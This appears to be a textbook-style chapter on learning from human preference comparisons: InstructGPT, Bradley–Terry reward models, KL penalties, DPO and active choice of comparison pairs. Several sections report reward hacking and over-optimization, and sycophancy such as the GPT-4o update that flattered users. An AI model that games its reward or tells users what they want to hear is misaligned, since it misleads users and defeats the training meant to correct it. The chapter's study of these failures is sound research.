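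In ten simulated environments, several kinds of feedback were competitive with comparisons. Descriptions, which assign a value to a whole group of similar situations, generally gave the best results. But software generated all the feedback, so a perfect demonstration took no more effort than a comparison. Other kinds of feedback can carry as much information as comparisons or more, so the case for comparisons depends mostly on how easy people find them.

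### Early results with robots and games

Christiano and colleagues trained software to control robots and play Atari games without showing it the true score. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to choose the better one. After 700 choices, the robots performed nearly as well as robots trained on the true score. Atari was harder, and after 5,500 choices the software had made substantial progress on most of the seven games but never got past the first level of Qbert. They also taught a robot to do backflips, for which they had no scoring formula, with 900 choices that took less than an hour.

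The timing of the feedback made a large difference. When the team collected all its comparisons at the start, the reward model had no information about behaviour that appeared later. In the tennis-like game Pong, the software sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to endless rallies. Collecting comparisons throughout training prevented this. The team also tried asking people to compare pairs on which several reward models disagreed, but this worsened results on some tasks.

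### The four stages in InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model. They called the result InstructGPT, and its stages became the standard ones:

1. **Demonstrations.** A team of about 40 contractors wrote responses to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the results. This dataset had about 13,000 prompts.
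2. **Comparisons.** For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's responses. A ranking of four responses gives six pairs, and a ranking of nine gives 36.
3. **Reward model.** The researchers trained a model with six billion parameters to read a prompt and a response and output a single score.
4. **Optimization.** The language model wrote responses to about 31,000 prompts, and the reward model scored them. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the language model to raise its scores. This stage needed no human labels.

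Developers can repeat the last three stages with comparisons of the newest model's responses, although most of InstructGPT's comparisons were of responses from the model trained on demonstrations.

Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where the prompt contained all the necessary information, InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%). It was no less biased, and it got worse at some standard language tests, but mixing ordinary text prediction back into the training recovered most of that loss.

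### From a choice to a score

The reward model's training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers one output. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of replies A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ is the logistic function from the first section.

Suppose reply A tells the author which rule the comment broke and quotes the offending phrase, while reply B says only that the comment "violated our guidelines". The reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model predicts a 69% probability, σ(0.8), that an annotator will prefer A.

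The likelihood of a whole set of comparisons is the product of the probabilities that the model gave to the annotators' actual choices. Training makes it as large as possible, or equivalently minimises the average of

−ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

The loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37 if the annotator chooses A and −ln 0.31 = 1.17 if the annotator chooses B. As in logistic regression, the slope of the loss with respect to the score difference is the prediction minus the label. This is −0.31 for A and +0.69 for B, so training adjusts the scores more than twice as strongly after a surprising choice as after an expected one.

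The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to both would not change the result, so a score of 1.2 means nothing by itself. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero, which gave the scores a reference point.

The Bradley–Terry model also implies that mistakes disappear as the gap grows. With a gap of 5, the probability that an annotator picks the higher-scoring reply is 99.3%. But real annotators sometimes misread a reply or click the wrong button, however obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers were random, so the predicted probability can never exceed 95%.

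### The KL penalty

A reward model is reliable only for replies similar to those that people compared. If training simply raised the score, the language model could drift towards strange replies that the reward model overrates. The usual safeguard is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the one trained on demonstrations. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the distance:

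KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) ln [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to reply y after prompt x, π_ref(y | x) is the reference model's probability, and the sum covers all possible replies. Researchers call π the policy. The divergence is zero when the two models are identical, and its unit is the nat. Training then tries to maximise

average r(x, y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

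where β is the penalty weight. The best possible policy has an exact formula:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. π* is the best policy because the objective for one prompt equals β ln Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest when π equals π*.

Suppose A and B are the only possible replies and the reference model writes each half the time. With a penalty weight of 0.5, A becomes exp(0.8 / 0.5) = 4.95 times as likely as B, so its probability is 83%. The average score is then 1.07 and the divergence is 0.24 nats, so the objective is 1.07 − 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.95. Always writing A would give 0.85 because the penalty is larger, and leaving the model unchanged would give 0.80. With a penalty weight of 0.1, A becomes 2,981 times as likely as B, and its probability exceeds 99.9%.

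A weight of 1 would give A a probability of 69%, the same as the predicted share of annotators who prefer it. Any smaller weight would raise A's probability above that share.

A real language model can write too many replies for anyone to calculate Z(x). Developers instead sample replies, score them and use PPO to make the high-scoring ones more likely, while limiting how much each update can change the model.

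### DPO: skipping the reward model

This procedure is complicated and can be unstable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to avoid both the separate reward model and reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, starts by taking logarithms in the formula for the best policy and solving for the score:

r(x, y) = β ln [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β ln Z(x)

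The last term is still too hard to calculate, but it is the same for every reply to a given prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, so the term cancels. Putting the trainable policy π in place of π* gives the DPO loss for one comparison:

−ln σ( β ln [π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred)] − β ln [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)] )

This is the reward model's loss with the language model's own probabilities in place of the scores. In the worked case with a penalty weight of 0.5, the ratios are 0.83 / 0.5 for reply A and 0.17 / 0.5 for reply B. Half the difference between their logarithms is 0.8, the same as the gap between the original scores. At the start of training, both ratios are 1, so the implied preference is 50% and the loss is 0.69.

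Each training step makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. The step is larger when the current model ranks the pair wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

In tests on models with up to six billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO and did at least as well at summaries and single-turn dialogue. It is also much simpler to run, because the language model doesn't have to write new replies during training. But a fixed set of comparisons gives no information about replies that the model only starts writing later. Christiano and colleagues saw the same problem in Pong.

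### What still depends on human comparisons in 2026

Human comparisons are now one source of reward among several. When software can check an answer, developers don't need a reward model. A program can run tests on code, compare a mathematical answer with the known one or check a proof, and the result becomes the reward. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason with rule-based rewards.

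Comparisons still matter for qualities that a program can't check, such as tone, helpfulness and writing quality. In their 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues describe the comparison-based pipeline as the standard way to align language models with human values and treat automatically checked rewards as an extension of it. They also note that people's comparisons are used to rank finished models. AI judges can also supply some of the comparisons.

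A single model can combine all of these. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes reinforcement learning with many reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules for its models, and whether users like them. It does not give each signal's weight, so outsiders can't tell how much of the result depends on human comparisons. For the forum, a program could check that a reply is under 100 words and links to the right rule, but moderators would still have to judge whether it is fair.

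### When the reward model is wrong

Suppose annotators usually preferred the more apologetic of two replies. The reward model might then give its highest scores to replies that apologise five times and never mention the rule. With enough training, the language model will learn to write such replies. Researchers call this over-optimization, or reward hacking.

Measuring overoptimization with human judges would take a huge number of labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model instead. They had it label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then optimized language models against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model. Both scores rose at first, but then the gold score fell while the proxy score kept rising.

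Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score followed one of two formulas, depending on the method:

- Reinforcement learning: d(a − b ln d)
- Best-of-n sampling, which generates n replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score: d(a − b d)

The constants a and b depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data it was trained on, and they differ between the two methods. In the second formula, the score peaks at d = a / 2b, and the improvement falls to zero at twice that distance.

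One cause is that the highest of many imperfect scores is often high partly by luck, so choosing the top-scoring reply also selects for errors. But Gao and colleagues showed that if the errors were independent and normally distributed, this selection would only slow the improvement, never reverse it. The fall must also have another cause, probably that the reward model makes larger errors on unfamiliar replies.

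More comparisons and larger reward models both helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. For a given distance from the starting model, the KL penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, so it had the same effect as stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

That leaves the question of when to stop. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proved that under simplified assumptions the improvement in true quality can't exceed

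s √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where s is the standard deviation of quality among the possible replies, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of replies relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, and the best of many normally distributed values rises very slowly as their number grows. The team tested the general pattern with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the fit was excellent (R² of 97–99%).

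The result suggests that the permitted divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats of divergence. Additional comparisons also bring diminishing returns. With p at 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the maximum improvement by only about 40%.

DPO also has this problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall in quality, as judged by GPT-4, for DPO and similar methods. Correcting for reply length, a simple feature that models can learn to favour, did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

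Besides stopping early and collecting fresh comparisons, developers can train several reward models (an ensemble) and distrust replies whose scores differ widely between models. Suppose three reward models score one reply 2.0, 1.9 and 0.1, and another 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9. The first has the higher average, but a pessimistic rule that compares the replies' lowest scores would choose the second. Aouad and colleagues cite evidence that ensembles and pessimism reduce over-optimization. Neither would help if all the reward models had learned the same mistake from the annotators.

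### Approval in place of truth

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, is a mistake of this kind. Suppose someone whose comment was hidden writes, "Your rules allow insults if the other person started it", which is false. An annotator may prefer a reply that agrees to one that corrects the commenter.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how optimization can turn annotators' slight preference for agreement into a model's usual behaviour. Suppose annotators choose the agreeing reply 55% of the time, which is a score difference of only 0.2 under the Bradley–Terry model. If the language model originally agrees in 20% of its replies and all replies of each type score the same, training with a penalty weight of 0.5 raises that figure to 27%, and a weight of 0.1 raises it to 65%.

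Whether a reward model favours agreement depends on how strongly annotators prefer it, as well as how often. Under light optimization, it depends on the average log-odds of annotators choosing the agreeing reply, across pairs with one agreeing and one correcting reply. Suppose annotators choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time in each of nine such pairs, but only 1% of the time in a tenth, where agreeing would be dangerous. The average log-odds are slightly negative, so the reward model favours correction on the whole.

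Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. Choosing the highest-scoring of several responses made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others. RLHF can therefore make a model more truthful when annotators reward corrections.

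They propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any response that agrees with a false belief. In the forum example, a penalty of 0.2 would cancel the bias and keep agreement at 20%. The penalty requires software that can detect such agreement, and a language model could learn to exploit that software's mistakes too. The team did not test the penalty but cites an earlier experiment in which a similar one worked.

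### The GPT-4o episode

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI, it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company finished releasing the update on April 25, changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode.

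The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had looked beneficial individually but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company did not report an experiment isolating the ratings' effect. The explanation is still plausible, because users were rating replies to their own messages. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy is worse when the person who writes the prompt also judges the answer, because that person may believe a mistake contained in the prompt.

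OpenAI's checks failed to stop the release. The update did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. But the user trials measured approval, much like the new reward, so they were unlikely to reveal that approval was the problem. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive results from users. It later promised to add such tests, and to block a release over problems with behaviour even when test results are good.

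### Annotators who disagree

Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, which is a Cohen's kappa of 0.46 if chance agreement is 50%. To save money, the team usually had only one contractor label each comparison, so most disagreements went unrecorded.

A reward model trained on such data can't distinguish error from disagreement. The 69% prediction in the worked case could mean that every moderator slightly prefers reply A and sometimes chooses B by mistake, or that 69% of moderators firmly prefer A and 31% firmly prefer B. The scores are the same in both cases, and with a penalty weight of 0.1 the language model almost always writes A. This is reasonable in the first case, but in the second almost a third of the moderators rarely get the reply they want.

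Testing with new annotators doesn't necessarily reveal the problem. Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had. In a separate test, reward models predicted the choices of contractors outside their training data with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for those in it. But the new contractors came from the same suppliers and followed instructions that OpenAI's researchers had written. Most of the original contractors were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia.

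Ouyang and colleagues suggest having several people label each comparison and giving more weight to a minority group's preferences when a text particularly affects that group. Developers could also train models that adapt to different groups. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI similarly said that one default personality could not suit everyone and promised users a choice. A forum with one policy for everyone would still have to decide whose preferences count.

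### The statistical case against learning from preferences

Rodemann and colleagues argue that developers should not simply train models to match observed human behaviour. Part of their argument comes from survey research. The people who give feedback may differ systematically from the people whom the model will affect, and some people never respond. Those who do respond may tend to agree with whatever they read, or to choose the first option. More data reduces random error but does not remove these biases.

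Preferences can also change in response to the model. A moderator who reads hundreds of apologetic replies may come to expect apologies and then favour them in the next round of comparisons. Rodemann and colleagues call this reflexivity. It undermines the assumption that the model is learning a fixed set of preferences.

Even honest, stable preferences may not fit on a single scale. People sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, although most accept on reflection that this is inconsistent. A group's preferences can form a cycle like this even when each member's are consistent. Suppose three moderators rank three replies as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. The Bradley–Terry model can't represent this cycle, so its best fit gives all three replies the same score and predicts a 50% preference for every pair. Arrow's impossibility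 theorem shows that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can always satisfy a few mild fairness conditions.

Rodemann and colleagues would rather train models on explicit principles and use explanations to correct them after training. They also suggest enforcing consistency when collecting preferences. Once a person has preferred A to B and B to C, the software would record a preference for A over C without asking. This reduces the number of questions, but a wrong answer can then lead to a wrong inference. If each answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are right is only 81%.

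Their own experiment gives limited support. They compared two ways of generating text from the same language model. One scored better on a measure of resemblance to human writing, and the other on a measure based on coherence and variety. Human judges preferred the second for coherence, by 66% to 34%. This shows that imitating human text is a poor way to please readers, but RLHF learns from readers' choices instead. They also relied on observed human preferences to decide which method was better.

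Defenders of RLHF can reply that it works for a defined purpose. Rodemann and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT performed better than much larger models by matching the preferences of a particular group. Better sampling and randomly ordered options would reduce some of the survey biases. Written principles also have the aggregation problem, because people have to agree on them and on how to apply them, but they are easier to inspect and dispute than the parameters of a reward model. The forum could write down the rules its members accept, such as never repeating an insult in a reply, and use comparisons for matters of tone that are hard to put into a rule.

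## Choosing which comparisons to ask people for

A reward model usually improves with more comparisons, but each one takes a moderator's time, so the forum may want software to select the most useful. Each query consists of a prompt, two replies to it and a person to compare them, which gives more to choose from than in ordinary labelling. With 30 draft replies to each of 1,000 hidden comments and ten moderators, the forum has about 4.35 million possible queries. In tests of DPO, asking about the comparisons that are hardest for the reward model to predict has mostly done no better than picking pairs at random. Pairs of very unequal quality worked much better in one large experiment, but an AI judge, a language model that stands in for the annotator, made the comparisons.

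### Putting bounds on a score

A single reward model gives no indication of how reliable its scores are. An ensemble does, because reward models that start from different random parameters tend to agree about replies similar to those already compared and to disagree about unfamiliar ones. If r(y) is the average score for reply y and s(y) is the standard deviation of the scores, the confidence bounds are

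upper(y) = r(y) + c · s(y)

lower(y) = r(y) − c · s(y)

where a larger c gives wider bounds. Putting the bounds into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a range for the probability that an annotator prefers reply i to reply j:

P_max(i over j) = σ(upper(i) − lower(j))

P_min(i over j) = σ(lower(i) − upper(j))

Suppose the forum has four draft replies, A to D, to the same author. Moderators have often compared replies like A and D, but rarely replies like B and C.

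| Reply | Average score | Half-width | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| B | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| C | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| D | −1.0 | 0.2 | −1.2 | −0.8 |

### Five rules for choosing a pair

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, compared several rules for choosing a pair. Five of them use these bounds:

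| Rule | What it selects | Pair in the example |
|---|---|---|
| InfoMax | The pair with the largest P_max − P_min | B and C |
| Double Thompson sampling (DTS) | The top reply in each of two random draws of the scores | Two of A, B and C |
| MaxMinLCB | The reply with the best worst-case chance of winning, and its most dangerous rival | A and B |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) | The top reply in one random draw and the bottom reply in another | D and one of the others |
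| DeltaUCB | The pair with the largest P_max | B and D |

InfoMax considers only uncertainty. The probability that a moderator prefers B to C could be anywhere from 14%, which is σ(0.8 − 2.6), to 90%, which is σ(2.8 − 0.6). No other pair has such a wide range.

DTS and MaxMinLCB come from research on dueling bandits. A bandit problem, named after slot machines, involves choosing repeatedly among options whose payoffs are unknown. In the dueling version, the learner chooses two options at a time and finds out only which one wins. It tries to keep its regret low, meaning the total quality it loses by not always choosing the best option. DTS draws a random score for each reply from between its bounds, takes the highest, and redraws until a different reply comes top. D never comes top, because its upper bound is below every other reply's lower bound. MaxMinLCB uses no random draws. It selects

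i = the reply with the largest min_j P_min(i over j)

j = the reply with the smallest P_min(i over j)

A's worst case is a 27% chance of beating B. Every other reply has a lower worst case, so the rule pairs A with B. Low regret is a sensible goal when users see the replies being tested, because each poor reply gives a user a worse answer.

Melikidze and colleagues designed the last two rules to find large differences in quality. DeltaUCB selects B and D because, on the most optimistic assumptions, a moderator would prefer B to D 98% of the time, σ(2.8 + 1.2). DRTS always selects D as the worst reply in this example, and pairs it with A about 42% of the time, B 35% and C 22%. The random draws give uncertain replies some chance of being selected.

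### A test with 30 language models

The experiment ran in rounds of 64 prompts:

1. Thirty openly available language models, with between 0.5 billion and 671 billion parameters, each wrote a response to every prompt.
2. An ensemble of small networks, built on an existing reward model, scored the responses.
3. One of the rules selected two responses to each prompt.
4. An AI judge, Qwen 3 235B, rated both responses for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction-following. The one with the higher average counted as preferred.
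5. The researchers retrained the ensemble on the comparisons so far.

Melikidze and colleagues used about 60,000 comparisons, one per prompt, to fine-tune a model with eight billion parameters by DPO. They tested it on mathematics, instruction-following, truthfulness and AlpacaEval 2, a test of general preference. They also trained a separate reward model on the same comparisons. The table shows the judge's average ratings out of 5 and the gains over the starting scores, which were 0.506 for the language model and 0.290 for the reward model.

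| Rule | Gain with DPO | Gain for reward model | Rating of preferred response | Rating of rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | +0.046 | +0.278 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| InfoMax | +0.016 | +0.297 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| DTS | +0.023 | +0.224 | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| MaxMinLCB | +0.016 | +0.230 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| DRTS | +0.127 | +0.312 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.339 | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| MaxMin (judge rates all 30) | +0.111 | +0.318 | 4.9 | 1.6 |
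| DeltaQwen (no judge) | +0.137 | +0.100 | 4.5 | 2.9 |

For DPO, the two large-gap rules, DRTS and DeltaUCB, clearly beat choosing pairs at random, while the pure-uncertainty and dueling-bandit rules did worse than random. With either large-gap rule, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons were more useful than 60,000 random ones.

These averages depend heavily on AlpacaEval 2, where the gains were much larger than on the other tests. Without it, the average gain is 0.083 for DRTS, 0.067 for DeltaUCB and 0.036 for random pairs, so both methods still beat random pairs, but by less. When the team repeated the selection with five random seeds, DRTS gained 0.114 on average and DeltaUCB 0.101, somewhat less than in the main results.

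The team used an AI judge instead of people to compare all of these responses, which made large experiments affordable. They do not present it as a full replacement for people. In one check, it agreed with human preferences 62.7% of the time. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the rules would perform with moderators, who might judge the same close pair differently on different days.

### Why the best reply is not the most instructive pair

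The judge's ratings explain much of the pattern. DTS and MaxMinLCB paired two excellent responses, so DPO made one excellent response less likely relative to another, which teaches the model little. InfoMax mostly selected responses from small, older models because the quality of those responses was hard to predict, so even the preferred responses were mediocre. DRTS and DeltaUCB paired a good response with a bad one, which gave DPO a clear direction in which to change the model.

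However, the judge's answer to such a comparison is easy to predict. DeltaQwen therefore doesn't use a judge. It pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, and assumes that the larger model's response is better. DeltaQwen had the highest average gain with DPO, so much of the benefit of large gaps must come from the contrast between the two responses rather than from the judge's answers. It did much worse with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, while DRTS and DeltaUCB remained among the best methods.

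The results for reward models were different. Random pairs and InfoMax did almost as well as DRTS, and DeltaQwen did far worse than any of them. In the five repeated runs, DRTS gained 0.277 on average and DeltaUCB 0.282, about the same as random pairs gained in the main experiment. A reward model has to compare all kinds of replies, including pairs in which both are good, so it needs varied comparisons. One trained only on DeltaQwen's pairs could do well in training just by recognising the larger model's style.

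### D-optimal design: covering every kind of difference

Statisticians have a standard way to measure this kind of variety. Suppose a reward model computes a reply's score as a weighted sum of its features, and Δφ is the list of differences between two replies' features. In their 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues give the information that one comparison q supplies about the weights as

I(q) = p(1 − p) Δφ Δφᵀ

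where p is the predicted probability that the annotator prefers the first reply, and Δφ Δφᵀ is a matrix containing the products of the differences. A comparison is informative if its outcome is uncertain and the replies differ substantially. For B against C, p(1 − p) is 0.25. For B against D it is only 0.05. But if B and C had almost identical features, comparing them would reveal little, however uncertain the outcome.

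D-optimal design selects the set of comparisons Q that maximises

log det Σ I(q), summed over the comparisons in Q

The determinant (det) is large only if the comparisons give information about every weight. Suppose replies differ only in courtesy and detail, and the forum can ask ten questions. Each question compares two replies that differ by one unit in one feature. People are equally likely to choose either reply, so each question adds 0.25 to the information about that feature's weight. Ten questions about courtesy give a determinant of 2.5 × 0 = 0. Nine about courtesy and one about detail give 2.25 × 0.25 = 0.56, and five of each give 1.25 × 1.25 = 1.56. The region of plausible weights is 40% smaller with the even split than with nine and one.

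The forum could choose these questions before anyone answers. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, extended a theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz to lists of two or more replies. They showed that maximising the determinant also minimises the greatest uncertainty about any list, and that with d features the plan needs at most d(d + 1)/2 different lists. Random selection can be much less efficient, because if only one pair in 1,000 shows the effect of some feature, it will rarely include such a pair.

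The value of p depends on the weights, which nobody knows when the comparisons are planned in advance, so Mukherjee and colleagues leave p(1 − p) out of their design. Their plan therefore can't avoid comparisons whose outcomes turn out to be obvious.

### A guarantee that depends on the difficulty

Even a design that includes p(1 − p) aims to estimate all the weights accurately, while a reward model mainly needs to put each pair in the right order. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, provide the first guarantee for this problem that depends on how difficult the particular comparisons are. Earlier guarantees covered only the worst case. Let z be the feature differences for one comparison, θ the true weights, λ the share of questions spent on each comparison, and H(λ) the resulting average information. The difficulty is

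ρ* = min_λ max_z [ zᵀ H(λ)⁻¹ z / (zᵀθ)² ]

The numerator measures the remaining uncertainty about the gap between two scores, and the denominator is the square of the true gap. The best plan distributes the questions to make the hardest comparison as easy as possible. The number of answers needed to order every pair correctly, with high probability, grows in proportion to ρ*, apart from logarithmic factors and some additional terms, including the answers needed for a first rough estimate.

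Zhao and Jun also proved that no reliable method can do much better on this main term. Every such method needs at least 8κρ* answers, up to a factor that depends on the required confidence, where κ = σ(G)(1 − σ(G)) and G is the largest true gap. This minimum is 0.84ρ* when G is 2 but only 0.05ρ* when G is 5, so the lower bound is weaker when some comparisons are very one-sided.

They also propose a simpler rule, which asks about the comparison with the largest value of

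half-width of the estimated gap − size of the estimated gap

If the half-widths of the four replies add up, A against B and B against D both have a half-width of 1.2, so a rule based on width alone would treat them the same. But the estimated gap is 0.2 for A against B and 2.8 for B against D. The new rule gives them 1.0 and −1.6, and the negative value means the order is already settled. B against C has the highest value, 1.8. In an idealised case with 100 features, 99 gaps of 1 and one gap of 0.1, this rule needs on the order of 200 answers, compared with 10,000 for a rule based on width.

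On a public set of comparisons from Anthropic, the rule produced more accurate reward models than five alternatives, including random selection. D-optimal design started well but stopped improving. Choosing the comparison with the smallest estimated gap started slowly and nearly caught up. In a separate test on artificial data, the smallest-gap method did far worse than the others because it kept selecting close calls that all depended on the same combination of features, and the answers revealed little about the rest.

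The guarantee assumes fixed preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model. People must also answer every selected question a second time, because the algorithm's confidence bounds are not valid for questions chosen in response to earlier answers. The guarantee treats the new answers as independent, but a moderator would probably remember the old ones. Zhao and Jun leave open how a better reward model affects the language model trained on it.

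### Choosing who answers

The same mathematics can help choose the annotator. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give each annotator a reliability b, which can vary by topic:

P(i preferred to j) = σ(b(r(i) − r(j)))

An annotator with b = 0 answers at random, and one with a very high b almost always prefers the reply with the higher score. The information in an answer is now b²p(1 − p) Δφ Δφᵀ, and the method chooses the comparison and the annotator together to maximise the determinant. The table shows b²p(1 − p) for two of the forum's comparisons.

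| Comparison | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B against C (gap 0.2) | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.96 |
| B against D (gap 2.8) | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The most reliable moderator is by far the most informative on the close call but the least informative on the easy one, where they will almost certainly answer B. On the easy one, a moderator who sometimes errs reveals more about the size of the gap, because errors become rarer as the gap grows. Liu and colleagues proved that the most reliable annotator is not always the most informative. They conclude that lawyers should not be the only people who judge answers about law, but this goes further than their proof, which concerns random errors rather than different points of view.

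They tested the method on PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of language models' responses, with annotators divided into 14 groups and questions into 22 topics. After 5,000 comparisons, they used each reward model to choose among two to four responses to each question. The chosen responses had an average human rating of 69.7 when the method selected both comparisons and annotators, 68.7 with random selection, and 68.4 when it selected only the comparisons. Selecting both helped a little, but selecting only the comparisons didn't help. They estimated each group's reliability from existing comparisons, which a new forum would have to collect first.

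The single reliability figure also hides differences in what moderators value. If most moderators value brevity and one values warmth, the model will treat that moderator's consistent choices as errors. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) discusses whether developers should remove annotators who give too many unexpected answers, and whether annotators should represent the wider population. Removing annotators for unexpected answers could easily make the group less representative. The paper finds that existing RLHF projects make very different choices and often don't explain them. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) treats the choice of annotator as a separate step in active learning, in which the software also chooses between a person and a language model. It describes one method that tries to reflect the range of views in the population, and notes that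 the software could choose a particular annotator to represent a minority.

### When random pairs are hard to beat

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from active selection in online DPO, where the model being trained keeps writing new responses for comparison. The selection method first chose the prompts with the highest entropy, then the response pairs with the largest gap between the scores implied by DPO. Software supplied all the labels here too.

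The researchers fine-tuned a model with seven billion parameters on labels from three versions of GPT-5, and measured how often those judges preferred its responses to the starting model's:

| Judge | Random pairs | Active selection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 53.4% | 49.1% |

Active selection had no consistent advantage in tests with three smaller models and other judges. It also took 181 seconds per round, compared with nine for random selection. That is a serious drawback when software supplies the labels, but when people supply them, the extra three minutes could be small compared with the time they need.

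Active selection sometimes prevented a collapse. When one small model was trained to be harmless using random pairs, its average score on standard tests fell by 9.6 or 12.4 percentage points, depending on the judge, because some runs failed badly. With active selection, its score barely changed. But in a different task, another model lost 9.4 points with active selection and gained 1.1 with random pairs. The judges' preferences did not always reveal a collapse. In one run, the model ended up returning only empty responses, yet the judge preferred them to the starting model's responses more than 70% of the time.

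### What would reconcile the results

The two 2026 experiments with DPO agree more than their conclusions suggest. In both, the methods that relied on uncertainty did not consistently beat random pairs. Similarly, Christiano and colleagues found in 2017 that asking about pairs on which their reward models disagreed made some results worse. The 2026 results conflict mainly on large gaps, which helped a great deal in ActiveUltraFeedback but not in online DPO.

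One likely reason is that Melikidze and colleagues had responses from 30 models of very different quality, while Oh and colleagues used several responses from the same model, which probably differed much less. When Melikidze and colleagues used only their 15 largest models, their results were substantially worse, but using the five largest and five smallest worked about as well as using all 30.

The methods also measured gaps differently. ActiveUltraFeedback built its ensemble on a strong existing reward model, whereas the online method used the scores implied by the model being trained. At the start of DPO, that model is identical to the reference model, so every implied score is the same and the gaps are uninformative.

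An experiment could separate these explanations by testing random selection, DRTS and the online method on both kinds of response pool, with the same number of comparisons and the same source of scores. It should include a version of DeltaQwen, to show how much improvement is possible without asking anyone, and have people make at least some of the comparisons. It should also test the reward model and the fine-tuned language model separately, since the best comparisons for one may be poor for the other. A forum that drafts all its replies with one model is closer to the conditions that Oh and colleagues tested, so random pairs are a sensible default there. Adding some replies from a much weaker model might help more than a better acquisition function.

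## How generative models take instructions and ask questions in words

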